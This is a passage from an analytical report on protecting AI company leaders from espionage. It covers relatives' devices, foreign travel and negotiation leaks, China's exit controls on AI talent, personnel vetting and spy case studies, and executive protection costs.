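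Relatives' devices can also expose a leader. A spouse's or child's phone, if compromised, can record a call that the leader takes at the kitchen table. An old tablet she gave her son may still be signed in to her account and receive her messages, years after its last update. Removing old devices from the account takes a few minutes and is probably one of the most useful things a security team can help her do.

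There is some evidence that attackers target ordinary families. Starks reports that Apple sent notifications to the children of a bus driver and a stay-at-home mother in Ottawa, neither of whom had an obvious connection to a likely espionage target. Nobody has explained why the children were targeted, so these cases don't show that spies use children to reach their parents. But they make it harder to assume that an executive's children are too unimportant to target.

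A company has no right to inspect a spouse's phone, and a family may reasonably want to keep its contents private from an employer. Offering relatives free help with updates, account settings and suspicious messages is more realistic than demanding control of their phones. They should not have to hand over private data to get this help, because those with the most to hide will refuse it.

Executive assistants are easier to protect because they are employees. An assistant may read a leader's email, keep her calendar and arrange her calls, so spyware on the assistant's phone could reveal much of what spyware on the leader's would. But a company that protects people by seniority may give the chief executive a hardened phone and the assistant a standard one. It would make more sense to list everyone who can read the chief executive's messages or join her calls, and give them all the same protection.

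## Foreign travel and negotiation with governments

When a company leader travels abroad, even a well-protected phone has to connect to a network that the host government may control. The government may also control the border, the hotel and the room where talks take place. If the leader has come to negotiate with that government, its intelligence service has an obvious reason to find out what terms she would accept.

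### What the host controls

Border officials can question visitors, ask to see their devices and, in some countries, stop them from leaving. Under Chinese rules in force since September 15, 2026, officials checking a traveler's identity and reasons for travel may demand documents, electronic data and other information, according to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The rule covers both foreigners and citizens. It doesn't specify whether "electronic data" includes the contents of a phone. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who analyzed the rules, mention only checks against records such as passport use and travel history.

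A host government can also detain a visitor. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) mentions Min Zin, an American political analyst. The US government says China detained him in June 2026 and held him improperly, while China says it suspected him of breaking its laws. His case is a poor guide to how likely a government is to detain the head of a major American AI company, because that would cause a far bigger dispute.

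Hotel staff can enter a guest's room and open the safe. In 2014 the security company Kaspersky described a campaign called DarkHotel, in which attackers got into hotel networks in Asia. When chosen guests joined the Wi-Fi, the attackers offered them malware disguised as a software update. The targets included chief executives and senior research staff, so the campaign is better evidence than most that attackers single out executives. But Kaspersky didn't show that the host governments were behind it.

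A visitor's phone connects to local towers, so the local phone company can locate it and intercept its ordinary calls and texts. A host government may be able to get this access just by asking the company, while the Salt Typhoon hackers had to break into phone companies to get it. An encrypted app doesn't hide the visitor's location, and it can't protect a conversation in a room where the host has installed a microphone.

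### The value of a fallback position

A company's fallback position is the worst deal it would accept before walking away. Suppose a company wants to build a one-gigawatt data center abroad and would pay up to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, while the host government would sell it for 5. If neither side knows the other's limit, they might settle on 6.5 cents. If the host learns the company's limit, it can hold out for 7.9. A data center that draws a gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so the leak would cost the company

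8,760,000,000 × $0.014 ≈ $123 million a year.

In talks about chip supply, the most valuable secret may be the date when the company will run short. If a supplier's government knows this will happen in March, it can delay the talks until February. In talks about market access, the host government would like to know which conditions the company would accept, such as storing users' data locally or letting officials test its models.

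A host government can sometimes estimate a company's alternatives well without spying, and a company with an excellent offer from another country may want the host to know about it. A leak does the most harm when the company has no good alternative and is pretending to have one.

Friendly states have commercial interests too. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked and *The Guardian* published in 2013, British intelligence spied on delegates at the 2009 G20 summit in London, partly by setting up internet cafés where it could capture what they typed. Timor-Leste has accused Australia of bugging its government offices in 2004, when the two countries were negotiating over oil and gas. Australia has not publicly confirmed this. A data center deal may now be worth enough to tempt friendly states to spy on AI companies, though the targets in both of these cases were governments and neither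 case shows that such spying happens.

### Trips by AI company chiefs

The heads of AI companies now meet national leaders fairly often. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, in Seoul, together with the heads of the chipmakers Samsung and SK, to discuss chips and data centers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Prime Minister Narendra Modi in India that month. Altman met Kenya's president at the G7 summit in France in June 2026 (Ndege, 2026, *What Ruto's meeting with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman tells us*) and met Lee again around the time of the summit (서, 2026, *李, 샘 알트만·젠슨 황·혹 탄 연쇄 면담*).

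There is no public evidence of spying on these trips. They show that the host isn't always the negotiating partner. At a summit, a leader may have to worry about the intelligence services of both the host and the visiting delegations.

An AI company leader's talks with governments and companies can overlap closely. Shortly before the 2026 summit, Altman planned to visit Seoul to discuss memory chips with Samsung, according to ANI's *Sam Altman in South Korea* (2026). A government that learns what an AI company would pay for chips could pass the figure to a chip supplier in its country. The AI company should therefore assume that what it tells either the government or the supplier may reach the other.

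### Preparing for a trip

A travel security program starts with an approval step, in which someone checks who sent the invitation, who is paying and whether the leader has to go in person. This protects against needless exposure and against false invitations like the one that took the GE engineer to Nanjing. It works badly when a chief executive announces a trip at short notice, because her subordinates are unlikely to refuse it. The board could give the decision to its chair instead.

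Song and Guan advise Chinese technology companies to set "clearly defined information boundaries" before employees travel and to keep written records. An American company could likewise list what the traveler may reveal about the next model, the chip supply and the price. It can also postpone some decisions, since a leader can't reveal a limit that the board hasn't set, though she then can't close the deal during the trip.

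A briefing tells an executive whom she will meet, what their government wants and how to decline awkward questions. It mainly protects against elicitation. If she has practiced saying "we haven't announced that", she is less likely to correct a stranger's wrong guess about a release date. She may still forget after a long flight and two glasses of wine, and the briefing doesn't help if someone has bugged the room where she talks to colleagues.

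The company lends the leader a laptop and phone that hold only the documents she needs for the trip. If border officials copy the laptop or somebody steals it from her room, they get 20 documents instead of ten years of email. This protection disappears if she signs in to her usual account and the laptop downloads her mail, so she needs a temporary account as well. It is also much weaker if she brings her own phone to call her children. Even if a phone holds no files, someone who hacks it may be able to listen to her conversations through its microphone.

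Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that, starting at security level 4, people be given copies of sensitive files that expire after a set time or at the end of a project. This suits travel because the files on a laptop lost or stolen on the last day of a trip may be unreadable a week later. Someone could still photograph the screen before the files expire.

### During the trip

The most important rule is not to discuss the fallback position anywhere the host may have bugged, including the hotel, an official car or a borrowed office. RAND's level 4 allows discussion of extremely sensitive insights only in soundproofed, isolated rooms, which rules out a hotel suite.

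The rule is hard to follow when the talks change unexpectedly and the team has to agree on a reply by morning. The team could go for a walk without their phones, or ask their own country's embassy for a room. They could also number the likely outcomes before they leave, so they can say "option three" without naming a price. None of this helps if the host makes an offer they hadn't foreseen and they are too tired to go out.

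Calls home should go through an encrypted app, though a microphone in the room will still pick up the leader's half of the call.

A leader traveling abroad should keep her devices with her, because a few minutes alone with a laptop may be enough for someone to copy or alter it. RAND lists physical access to devices away from the office as an attack route. A host may ask visitors to leave their phones outside a meeting, which is a normal precaution but gives the host access to the phones until the meeting ends. If the delegation can spare a colleague, that person can wait outside with the phones.

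### After the return

The leader should report unusual contacts soon after she gets back, while she still remembers them. This protects against cultivation, which may have begun on the trip with just an exchange of phone numbers. People with security clearances may have to make similar reports to the government.

A chief executive might meet 80 people in four days, too many for a list of names to be of much use. It makes more sense to ask her who gave her gifts, pressed her for details or suggested staying in touch privately. Even then, she won't report an affair she wants to hide or a conversation that seemed innocent.

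Technicians can inspect her devices for malware and signs of tampering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for periodic deep inspections of high-sensitivity devices starting at level 3, though not specifically after travel. A clean result is only weak evidence that a device is safe, because good spyware can delete its traces. Whatever the inspection finds, the company should therefore copy the devices' contents in case it needs evidence later, then wipe or retire the devices. It should also close the temporary account. These steps keep an infection from spreading to the company's network, but they can't recover what a spy took during the trip.

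It is unclear how much a program like this reduces the risk. RAND based its travel measures on expert judgment, not on a comparison of trips with and without them. Such a comparison would be difficult. Suppose a company's leaders make 200 foreign trips a year, 2 percent of which lead to a compromise, and a program halves that rate. Incidents would fall from four a year to two, but chance alone could easily produce that change, and the company might not detect any of the incidents.

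### RAND's travel measures

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce travel restrictions at level 4 and tighten them at level 5.

| Subject | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign trips | Restrictions and advance approval, especially for high-risk destinations | Security review and senior approval for high-risk places and events; possible bans for some roles or destinations |
| Working while away | No access to protected insights from hotels or other temporary locations | No remote work on insights at all |
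| Talking about insights | Extremely sensitive ones only in soundproofed, isolated rooms | Only in approved secure areas |
| Mobile devices used for insight work | Hardened settings, such as Lockdown Mode | Same as level 4 |

The travel restrictions apply to staff with access to algorithmic insights. They would normally cover a research chief, but might not cover a finance chief who knows the company's price limit but not its training methods. An outside director might not count as staff. A company that wants to protect its negotiating positions would have to extend the restrictions to everyone who knows those positions.

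The emphasis on high-risk destinations leaves another gap, because a company will naturally list its home country's rivals and omit its allies. An ally bidding to host a data center may have more to gain from learning the company's price limit than a hostile state with no part in the deal. The company could rate each trip by what the host would gain from spying as well as by the country's reputation.

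RAND's experts argued a great deal about security measures that make work slower or more difficult. Both sides mostly accepted that strong security was necessary and burdensome, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the burden at a particular company. Travel restrictions may be especially burdensome for leaders, because travel is part of their job. A chief executive barred from a country may lose a deal to a competitor who went, whereas a researcher may miss a conference.

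### Sending a deputy or meeting at home

A company can send a deputy who knows less than the chief executive. If the deputy has only the opening offer and must call home before improving it, nobody can get the fallback position from him. The company then has to protect that call, and the talks take longer. A president may also refuse to meet a deputy, or take his arrival as a sign that the company isn't serious.

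Governments that want investment sometimes come to the company. In July 2026 Lee met Altman at a hotel in San Francisco and asked him to play an important part in three large national projects, according to 박 (2026), in *李, 올트먼에 “메가프로젝트 중요 역할 해달라”*. On the same trip Lee also met Amodei and the heads of the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom.

Meeting in the leader's own country means she doesn't have to cross a foreign border or use a foreign phone network, and she can return to her own office to confer. But if the meeting is at a hotel, the company doesn't control the building, and if it is at the company's headquarters, the company has to let foreign officials and their staff inside. Presidents may also be unwilling to travel to meet a small AI company.

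A company can also send its chief executive to the summit to build the relationship and have a small team settle the price later from its own offices. The executive still knows things worth stealing, but has less reason to discuss the most valuable figures while abroad.

### China's controls on its own AI leaders

China goes further than these company measures by controlling when some of its AI leaders may leave the country. In February 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to the Taipei Times (2025). This was guidance, not a formal ban. Those who traveled anyway had to report their contacts in detail afterward, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*.

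By May 2026, China required some AI company leaders to get official approval before going abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that the requirement applied to people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the controls now covered some relatives. According to 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips. This is not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether the families of everyone under restriction were covered. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources for both reports.

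Separate exit rules, which took effect on September 15, let ministries bar a citizen from leaving the country if he or she has broken export-control, technology-trade or other regulations in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The rules set no time limit on this ban, though other bans in the same article last from six months to three years. The authorities must explain the ban in writing unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

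Song and Guan conclude that officials can't use these rules to bar someone just for working at an AI company, and that the rules create no general system of exit approvals. The approvals Bloomberg described must therefore have some other basis. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control organization, reads the same article more broadly in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk. The text fits Song and Guan's reading better because it requires a violation, but its phrase "other regulations" could cover a great deal. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the news agency AFP that outsiders won't know how China uses the rules until it applies them.

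These controls show that Beijing values the people who build and run its AI companies, but not that it specifically fears foreign spies, because it has other reasons to keep these people at home. According to The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel*, officials behind the 2025 guidance worried that travelers might reveal confidential details, emigrate, transfer technology through acquisitions or licensing, or become bargaining chips if another country detained them. The last worry has a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at America's request.

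Manus, a Chinese AI company, is an example of the worry about acquisitions. Meta bought it for $2 billion, and Beijing later made Meta undo the deal, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). CISTEC cites reports that China barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country in March 2026 in connection with the sale. China could have lost the company without any espionage, because its owners were willing to sell. China's new rules on outbound investment, in force since July 1, also restrict sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

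The travel controls on relatives are especially consistent with a wish to keep talent. An executive who plans to emigrate will usually want to take her family, so limiting their travel makes it harder for her to leave for good, but it does little to stop her from revealing a secret at a conference. Fear of espionage could still play some part, since a foreign intelligence service might approach or threaten relatives abroad.

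The contact reports are the best sign that Beijing is worried about spying, because they are a standard way to detect attempts to cultivate a source. But Beijing would also learn about job offers and takeover talks from them. In July 2026 Chinese officials also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They are therefore probably worried about theft, though not necessarily theft from traveling executives.

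Even if espionage were Beijing's main concern, the controls would be weak evidence about leaders who can't copy a model, because they cover researchers as well as executives. The founder of a Chinese AI startup may also well be one of its best engineers, with access to the weights.

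## What personnel vetting can and cannot detect in a leader

Beijing makes people in AI who travel abroad report their foreign contacts, and the US requires people with security clearances to report many of theirs. The US requirement is part of a vetting process that begins before they see anything secret and continues until they leave the job. Travel briefings and hardened phones are designed for a leader who is on the company's side. Vetting checks whether she is, and whether someone could tempt or force her to change sides.

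### How vetting works

Suppose a company wants to hire a finance chief who grew up abroad and has invested in several startups. Thorough vetting would begin with her own account of her life. Applicants for a US clearance have long filled in Standard Form 86, which runs to more than 100 pages and covers homes, jobs, relatives, debts, foreign property and close foreign contacts. Lying on it is a crime. Honest answers tell investigators a lot about an applicant, and if she lies, they still have specific claims to check.

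Investigators compare a leader's answers with court, credit, school and employment records. They may find an unpaid tax bill or a directorship she left out. They are much less likely to find a private loan from a friend in another country, because it may not appear in any record they can search.

Next they interview her and people who know her. A former colleague may mention heavy gambling or a bitter dispute over shares. But the people she names as references will probably like her, and an assistant who still works for her has good reason to avoid criticizing her.

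US officials then judge the findings using 13 guidelines from a directive called SEAD-4, which cover matters such as foreign influence, finances and personal conduct. A large debt doesn't automatically disqualify someone. Officials consider how it arose and whether the person is paying it off, and they might worry more about a small debt that the person hid.

Once a leader has access, computers continuously check criminal, credit and other records for new entries. An arrest may come to light within days instead of at a review five years later, but a new friendship usually doesn't appear in these records.

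She must also report foreign travel and foreign contacts, as the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) requires of all cleared contractor staff. The manual also tells government agencies to analyze these reports for threats. Reporting is the part of vetting most likely to reveal cultivation early, but it depends on her telling the truth. An unwitting source may well report an investor she met in Dubai, since she has nothing to hide, but a witting agent won't.

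### Company screening and government clearances

A company can do most of this vetting itself on a smaller scale. It can hire investigators, call references and, with the candidate's consent, buy a credit report. But it can't search intelligence files to learn that an investor has worked for a foreign spy agency for ten years.

A company can't get a leader a US security clearance just by asking. A government agency has to decide that she needs classified information for the agency's work, and normally only US citizens qualify. A finance chief with only a French passport could therefore pass the strictest company screening and still be ineligible for a clearance, regardless of her loyalty.

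State law also limits what a company can keep from a leader it is vetting. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, Just Security, 2026) describes the law in California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters. An employer that buys an investigative report on someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry to them in writing, get their written permission, and let them request a copy.

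Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a candidate's right to a copy of the report on her can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because she shouldn't see her own counterintelligence assessment. He has a point, since a real agent could learn from the report what investigators had missed. But the right also protects a candidate whom investigators have confused with someone of the same name.

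### Cleared and excluded managers

American rules for classified contractors already cover leaders who don't handle the secrets themselves. Under Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a company that wants classified work must have a senior management official, a security officer and an insider threat official who are all eligible for classified access. The government also refuses companies that are under too much foreign ownership, control or influence.

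Other leaders may stay uncleared if the company formally excludes them from classified information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Key personnel*, a parallel rule for organizations that the commission oversees, requires the board to name the excluded officers and directors and affirm that they don't need classified information and won't have it. The board must also affirm that their positions don't allow them to harm the organization's classified work.

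Excluding a leader from weight access resembles only the first half of this affirmation. A finance chief who cannot read the weights may still decide whether the team guarding them gets 20 more people. A board that took the second half literally would find it hard to exclude her, but officials may read it loosely because nearly every director votes on a budget.

The top official must be cleared even if she never opens a classified file. By contrast, an AI company that vets people only by their access to model weights gives its chief executive the lightest check if she can't copy them.

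The clearance rule is a good official precedent for vetting leaders because of their authority. But it is poor evidence that spies prefer to target leaders, since its purpose is to make a trustworthy person answerable for classified information. A parent company can also avoid the rule by putting its classified work in a cleared subsidiary and having itself excluded from access to it, so the chief executive of an AI company that works for the Pentagon might not be cleared.

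### Clearances and crises among convicted spies

By 1985, American investigators were uncovering nearly a dozen espionage cases a year. Many of the people arrested held high-level clearances, according to *Espionage*, a history of American research on why people spy. The best-known group was the Walker spy ring. Its founder, John Walker, was a Navy communications specialist who had gone to the Soviet embassy in 1967, when his bar was losing money. Politicians and journalists began to doubt that clearance procedures worked, and the Pentagon set up a research center on personnel security.

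The center's broadest study, *Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947-2015* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses and compares their jobs, clearance levels and methods across three periods.

A list of spies who held security clearances is weaker evidence against vetting than it looks. People without clearances have few classified secrets to sell, so most people who sell them would hold clearances even if vetting worked very well. Nobody knows how many would-be spies vetting has rejected or deterred.

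The rate is also very low. Herbig's 209 people over 69 years come to about three a year. More than four million Americans were eligible for classified access in 2019, so even if all 209 had been cleared, that would be fewer than one known spy per million people a year. Vetting may partly explain this, but the rate would also be low if few people wanted to spy or if investigators never caught most spies.

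The Defense Intelligence Agency's vetting failed to detect Ana Montes, the Cuban agent whom RAND cites. Cuba had recruited her before she joined the agency in 1985, and she passed a polygraph test there in 1994.

Many others had no plan to spy when the government first cleared them. An article in a CIA journal describes three elements that lead a person to espionage: personality weaknesses, a life crisis that triggers the act, and an easy opportunity. Aldrich Ames fits this description well. He had worked at the CIA for more than 20 years when he offered secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, while short of money and going through a costly divorce. He too passed polygraph tests, in 1986 and 1991.

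David Charney, a psychiatrist who interviewed imprisoned spies, puts more weight on how the person sees the crisis. According to NOIR for USA, the organization that promotes his work, a future spy feels an intolerable sense of failure, and deciding to spy relieves it. The failure need not be visible to others. A founder worth $2 billion may feel like a failure because her former partner is worth $20 billion.

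These accounts fit the known cases, but the researchers started with people who had spied and then looked into their pasts. Divorces, debts and professional disappointments are very common, and hardly anyone responds to them by offering to spy. A crisis is therefore poor grounds for suspecting a leader, though the company has good reason to ask how she is doing and offer help. A check at hiring is not enough, because the crisis may come ten years later.

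Colleagues sometimes notice warning signs that don't appear in records. John Rowe worked for nearly 40 years as a test engineer for defense contractors and held clearances up to top secret, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Defense Contractor Sentenced*. His employer fired him as a possible insider threat after he broke security rules and asked whether he could get a Russian security clearance. He later offered secrets to an FBI employee posing as a Russian agent and was sentenced to more than ten years for attempted espionage. But few people are as indiscreet as Rowe, and a junior employee might hesitate to report a chief executive who asked the same question.

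### Peter Williams

The most relevant recent case is that of Peter Williams, an Australian who was general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defense contractor L3Harris. Trenchant finds software flaws, builds hacking tools that exploit them, and sells the tools to the US government and its close allies. Over three years Williams stole eight of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government.

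He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). The court later ordered him to pay $10 million in restitution to Trenchant and L3Harris, according to journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter, Zero Day. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million.

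Williams had almost certainly passed strict vetting early in his career. He had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, and in 2008 and 2009 was in a section that evaluated products for classified networks. The agency's *Candidate information* says that all of today's applicants must get a government clearance, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to have been much laxer then. It is less clear whether he still held a clearance while he was stealing, and the agency declined to say, according to Greene in *Peter Williams*. The case therefore shows only that a person who could probably once get a clearance may turn to crime more than a decade later, not that a current clearance failed.

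Letters to the court, reported in Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, describe what changed in between. Williams dated his depression and anxiety to early 2020. His workload grew, he became his family's only earner, and he ignored his wife's suggestions that he step back. His brother mentioned severe financial pressure.

Prosecutors thought he was simply greedy. He had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025, and he spent about $1.3 million on luxuries, including more than $718,000 on vacations. The letters asked for a lighter sentence, so the people who wrote them had reason to stress his suffering. But he could have been both depressed and greedy, and his spending could have left him short of money despite his high pay.

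It is hard to say which step of vetting would have caught Williams. A check on foreign contacts before April 2022 would have found nothing about the broker, because he first wrote to it that month, using the name John Taylor. He made the approach himself, so nobody needed to cultivate him. His theft was also hard to see on the network, where he had "super user" access and could view all activity. He copied the tools to a portable drive and removed anything that pointed to him.

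The executive's spending was the best clue. His luxuries cost more than half of his pre-tax pay. But a credit report lists debts, not vacations or cryptocurrency, and someone who earned over $775,000 in 2024 could buy a Porsche without surprising anyone. A company might have done better to ask him each year to list his income and large purchases. He could have lied, but investigators would then have had a specific false statement to look for.

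Questions about depression are riskier. Williams did not start therapy until August 2025, after he had confessed. An employer that treats a diagnosis as a security problem will discourage other people, nearly all of them innocent, from getting help.

The most serious failure came after the company knew it had a leak. The FBI warned Trenchant in October 2024 that some of its code had reached a foreign broker. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Williams became general manager the same month and oversaw the internal inquiry. In February 2025 he told a subordinate that the company was suspending the man. The company later fired the subordinate, who says he had taken nothing. In June Williams sold another tool, and days later he met with FBI agents to discuss the thefts.

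The FBI caught Williams because it ran its own investigation. By August it had his contracts with the broker and receipts for the cryptocurrency. A rule barring executives from overseeing inquiries into secrets they can access would have cost Trenchant almost nothing, and it would have worked without anyone having to predict that Williams would steal.

Williams could copy the tools himself, so he resembles a founder with access to model weights more than a finance chief without it. But his lawyer's argument in court, that the tools were commercial products and not classified, applies to both. An AI company's release plans and training methods are also mostly commercial secrets, and a person can sell them without touching anything that requires a clearance.

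### False alarms among 40 leaders

Even a good test for spies works poorly when hardly anyone tested is a spy. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 report by the US National Research Council, showed this for the polygraph, which records breathing, sweating, pulse and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. The report calculated how a fairly accurate test would perform at two settings on 10,000 hypothetical employees, ten of them spies.

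| Setting | Spies flagged | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Keeps false alarms low | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

At the first setting, the test flags 80 percent of the spies and 16 percent of the 9,990 innocent people, or about 1,600. At the second, it flags few innocent people, but most of the spies also pass and stay in their jobs.

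Now suppose an AI company gives the first version to 40 leaders. At the report's rate of one spy per thousand people, it should expect

40 × 0.001 = 0.04 spies,

and about

39.96 × 0.16 ≈ 6.4 false alarms.

The vetting would flag six executives and leave them worried, even though the company very likely had no spy. Each of the six would have about a 1 in 200 chance of being guilty. Firing them all would damage the company far more than most foreign intelligence services could.

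Leaders may be more likely than other employees to be spies if intelligence services prefer them. Suppose the rate were 20 times higher, at one in 50. On average, the company would then have 0.8 spies among its leaders, and the test would flag 0.64 spies and about 6.3 innocent leaders. More than nine in ten flagged leaders would still be innocent.

A sensible organization, however, treats a failed polygraph as a reason to investigate further. Suppose investigators follow up all 1,606 people in the first row, correctly identifying 90 percent of the spies and wrongly suspecting 5 percent of the others. They would be left with about seven spies and 80 innocent people, raising the share of spies among the suspects from 0.5 percent to about 8 percent. A second, independent source of evidence would raise it again. These rates are hypothetical, and real investigators may do better or worse, but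 following up is clearly better than relying on the polygraph alone.

Most AI companies couldn't use lie detectors anyway, because a 1988 federal law bars most private employers from screening staff with them. The same arithmetic applies to tools they can use, such as software that scores employees for suspicious behavior. It applies much less to a search for facts. Whether a leader has an undisclosed stake in a chip supplier is a matter of fact, and a company can act on such a stake without deciding whether she is a spy.

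### What vetting is good for

Vetting is probably most useful for finding facts that an intelligence service could exploit, such as a hidden stake, a gambling debt or a brother whose business depends on a foreign ministry. Once the company knows, it can keep the leader out of a related negotiation or help her sell the stake. A secret she has already told her employer is also less useful to a blackmailer.

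Vetting may also deter some people. An executive who means to sell secrets might turn down a job that requires yearly financial disclosure. People who never applied are very hard to count, so nobody knows how large this effect is.

Reporting duties also help loyal leaders. If all leaders must report gifts and repeated foreign contacts, a leader can mention an odd dinner without accusing anyone or looking foolish. Jan Marsalek's 60 trips to Russia would have looked strange in a travel log, but he could have cited Wirecard's business there, and the log would have helped only if someone with power over him had read it.

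A clearance lets officials show a leader classified warnings that no company program can supply, such as the name a foreign intelligence officer is using or the identity of a supplier that a foreign service has taken over. The FBI can also warn uncleared people, but it may have to leave out the details that would make the warning useful. However, knowing classified secrets makes a leader a more valuable target for spies.

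### Delay, intrusion and the stolen files

The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concluded that the US government's existing hiring and clearance procedures are too slow to bring in outside AI experts during a national security crisis. An AI company would have a similar problem if its chief executive resigned suddenly and the board's choice of successor needed a clearance. The company could vet several likely successors in advance, but this would reveal to them that they were being considered.

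Vetting also excludes able people, some for bad reasons. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Researchers start companies and become executives, so disqualifying people with foreign ties would exclude a large share of possible leaders. Others may refuse vetting because they don't want investigators asking their former spouses about private matters such as drinking.

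A vetting file is itself dangerous because it can be stolen. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 1.8 million of them were not applicants, and most of these were applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who cannot change them. American officials suspected China.

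The forms would be very useful to someone recruiting spies, because they listed debts, foreign relatives and past drug use, and people could be prosecuted for leaving anything out. An AI company's files on 40 leaders would be much smaller but easier to use, because everyone in them holds an important position. The company should keep the files off its ordinary network and delete what it no longer needs. In many cases it could record only its decision, for example that a leader's debt doesn't prevent the appointment, without keeping the bank statements.

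### Scaling vetting to access or to authority

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took a cruder approach, telling Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, including people inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access to them worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

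The next month, Khawam and Schnabel argued for judging people by their contacts and conduct instead. They want companies to scale vetting to the harm a person's access could cause. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their status and of government lists. People who query unreleased models or run tests for dangerous capabilities would face a review of their foreign travel, contacts and business ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire, an assessment based on factors drawn from SEAD-4, and continuous vetting.

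They would like the government to help. A national security memorandum of June 2026 lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways agencies may support AI companies. An agency could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. This would ease the conflict with California's law, and the agency could consult intelligence files. But a leader turned down this way might never learn why or be able to correct a mistake. The government can also lose files, as it did in the 2015 theft.

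For employees who handle models, the proposal is much better than a ban by nationality. It fits leaders less well, because Khawam and Schnabel wrote it for foreign employees and tied it to access. A chief executive who can't query an unreleased model would fall in the lowest group, even if she approves every security exception. The review of foreign contacts would also flag almost any executive, because the job involves regular travel to the same capitals and lasting business ties there. The reviewer therefore has to ask which contacts go beyond the job and whether the executive reported them.

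Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard vetting in the top two of their five security levels and think companies may need the government's help to provide it. Those levels still divide secrets among teams and require several people to act together, which makes sense only if some of the people who pass vetting will turn out to be untrustworthy.

A company could extend the same idea to leaders by grading positions on authority as well as access. The chief executive would get the strictest review. The finance chief might get the middle level because she sets the security budget, and an outside director with one vote might get a lighter review. The chief executive can fire the security chief, so he shouldn't judge her results. Those would have to go to the board's chair or to someone outside the company.

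## Executive protection, and how it compares with vetting and travel security

Anthropic's board has decided that some of the company's leaders need bodyguards. In 2025 a security firm studied the risks to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. From that study and growing media attention, the board concluded that there were "bona fide business-related, heightened security concerns" connected with their roles, according to *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026). Unlike vetting, executive protection does not involve checking whether a leader is loyal.

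### What executive protection buys

A protection program usually begins with a threat assessment, in which analysts look at who has threatened the leader, when she appears in public and how easily a stranger could find her home. They then try to distinguish the few people who might act from the many who only write angry posts. Recorded Future's *How to Protect Your People and Assets from Targeted Threats* recommends using such intelligence to decide where to put physical security and cybersecurity resources. The advice is sensible, though Recorded Future sells threat intelligence.

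Guards accompany the leader, inspect places before she arrives and sometimes stay at her house. The company may install alarms and cameras there and give her a car with a trained driver. Protection often covers the family too, because an attacker who can't get near the leader may go to her home.

Some programs also protect accounts and devices. A team might remove the leader's address from websites that sell personal data, look for impostor profiles or help her secure her private email. Nisos, a security firm, sells an assessment of what an attacker could find out about an executive.

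### Anthropic's and Meta's bills

Anthropic spent $2,745,874 on security for Dario Amodei in 2025, more than four times his salary of $654,167, and $1,293,629 on security for his sister Daniela. It also paid $97,055 for his personal travel by private jet, which his security program requires, bringing the total to about $4.1 million. The measures included personal protection, home surveillance, and private cars with drivers, according to Lin (2026), in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*. In 2026 the company also began protecting its finance chief, Krishna Rao, at a cost it hasn't disclosed.

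These figures come from the filing Anthropic made public in October 2026 before selling shares. The company didn't give a figure for 2024, so outsiders can't tell how fast the spending has grown.

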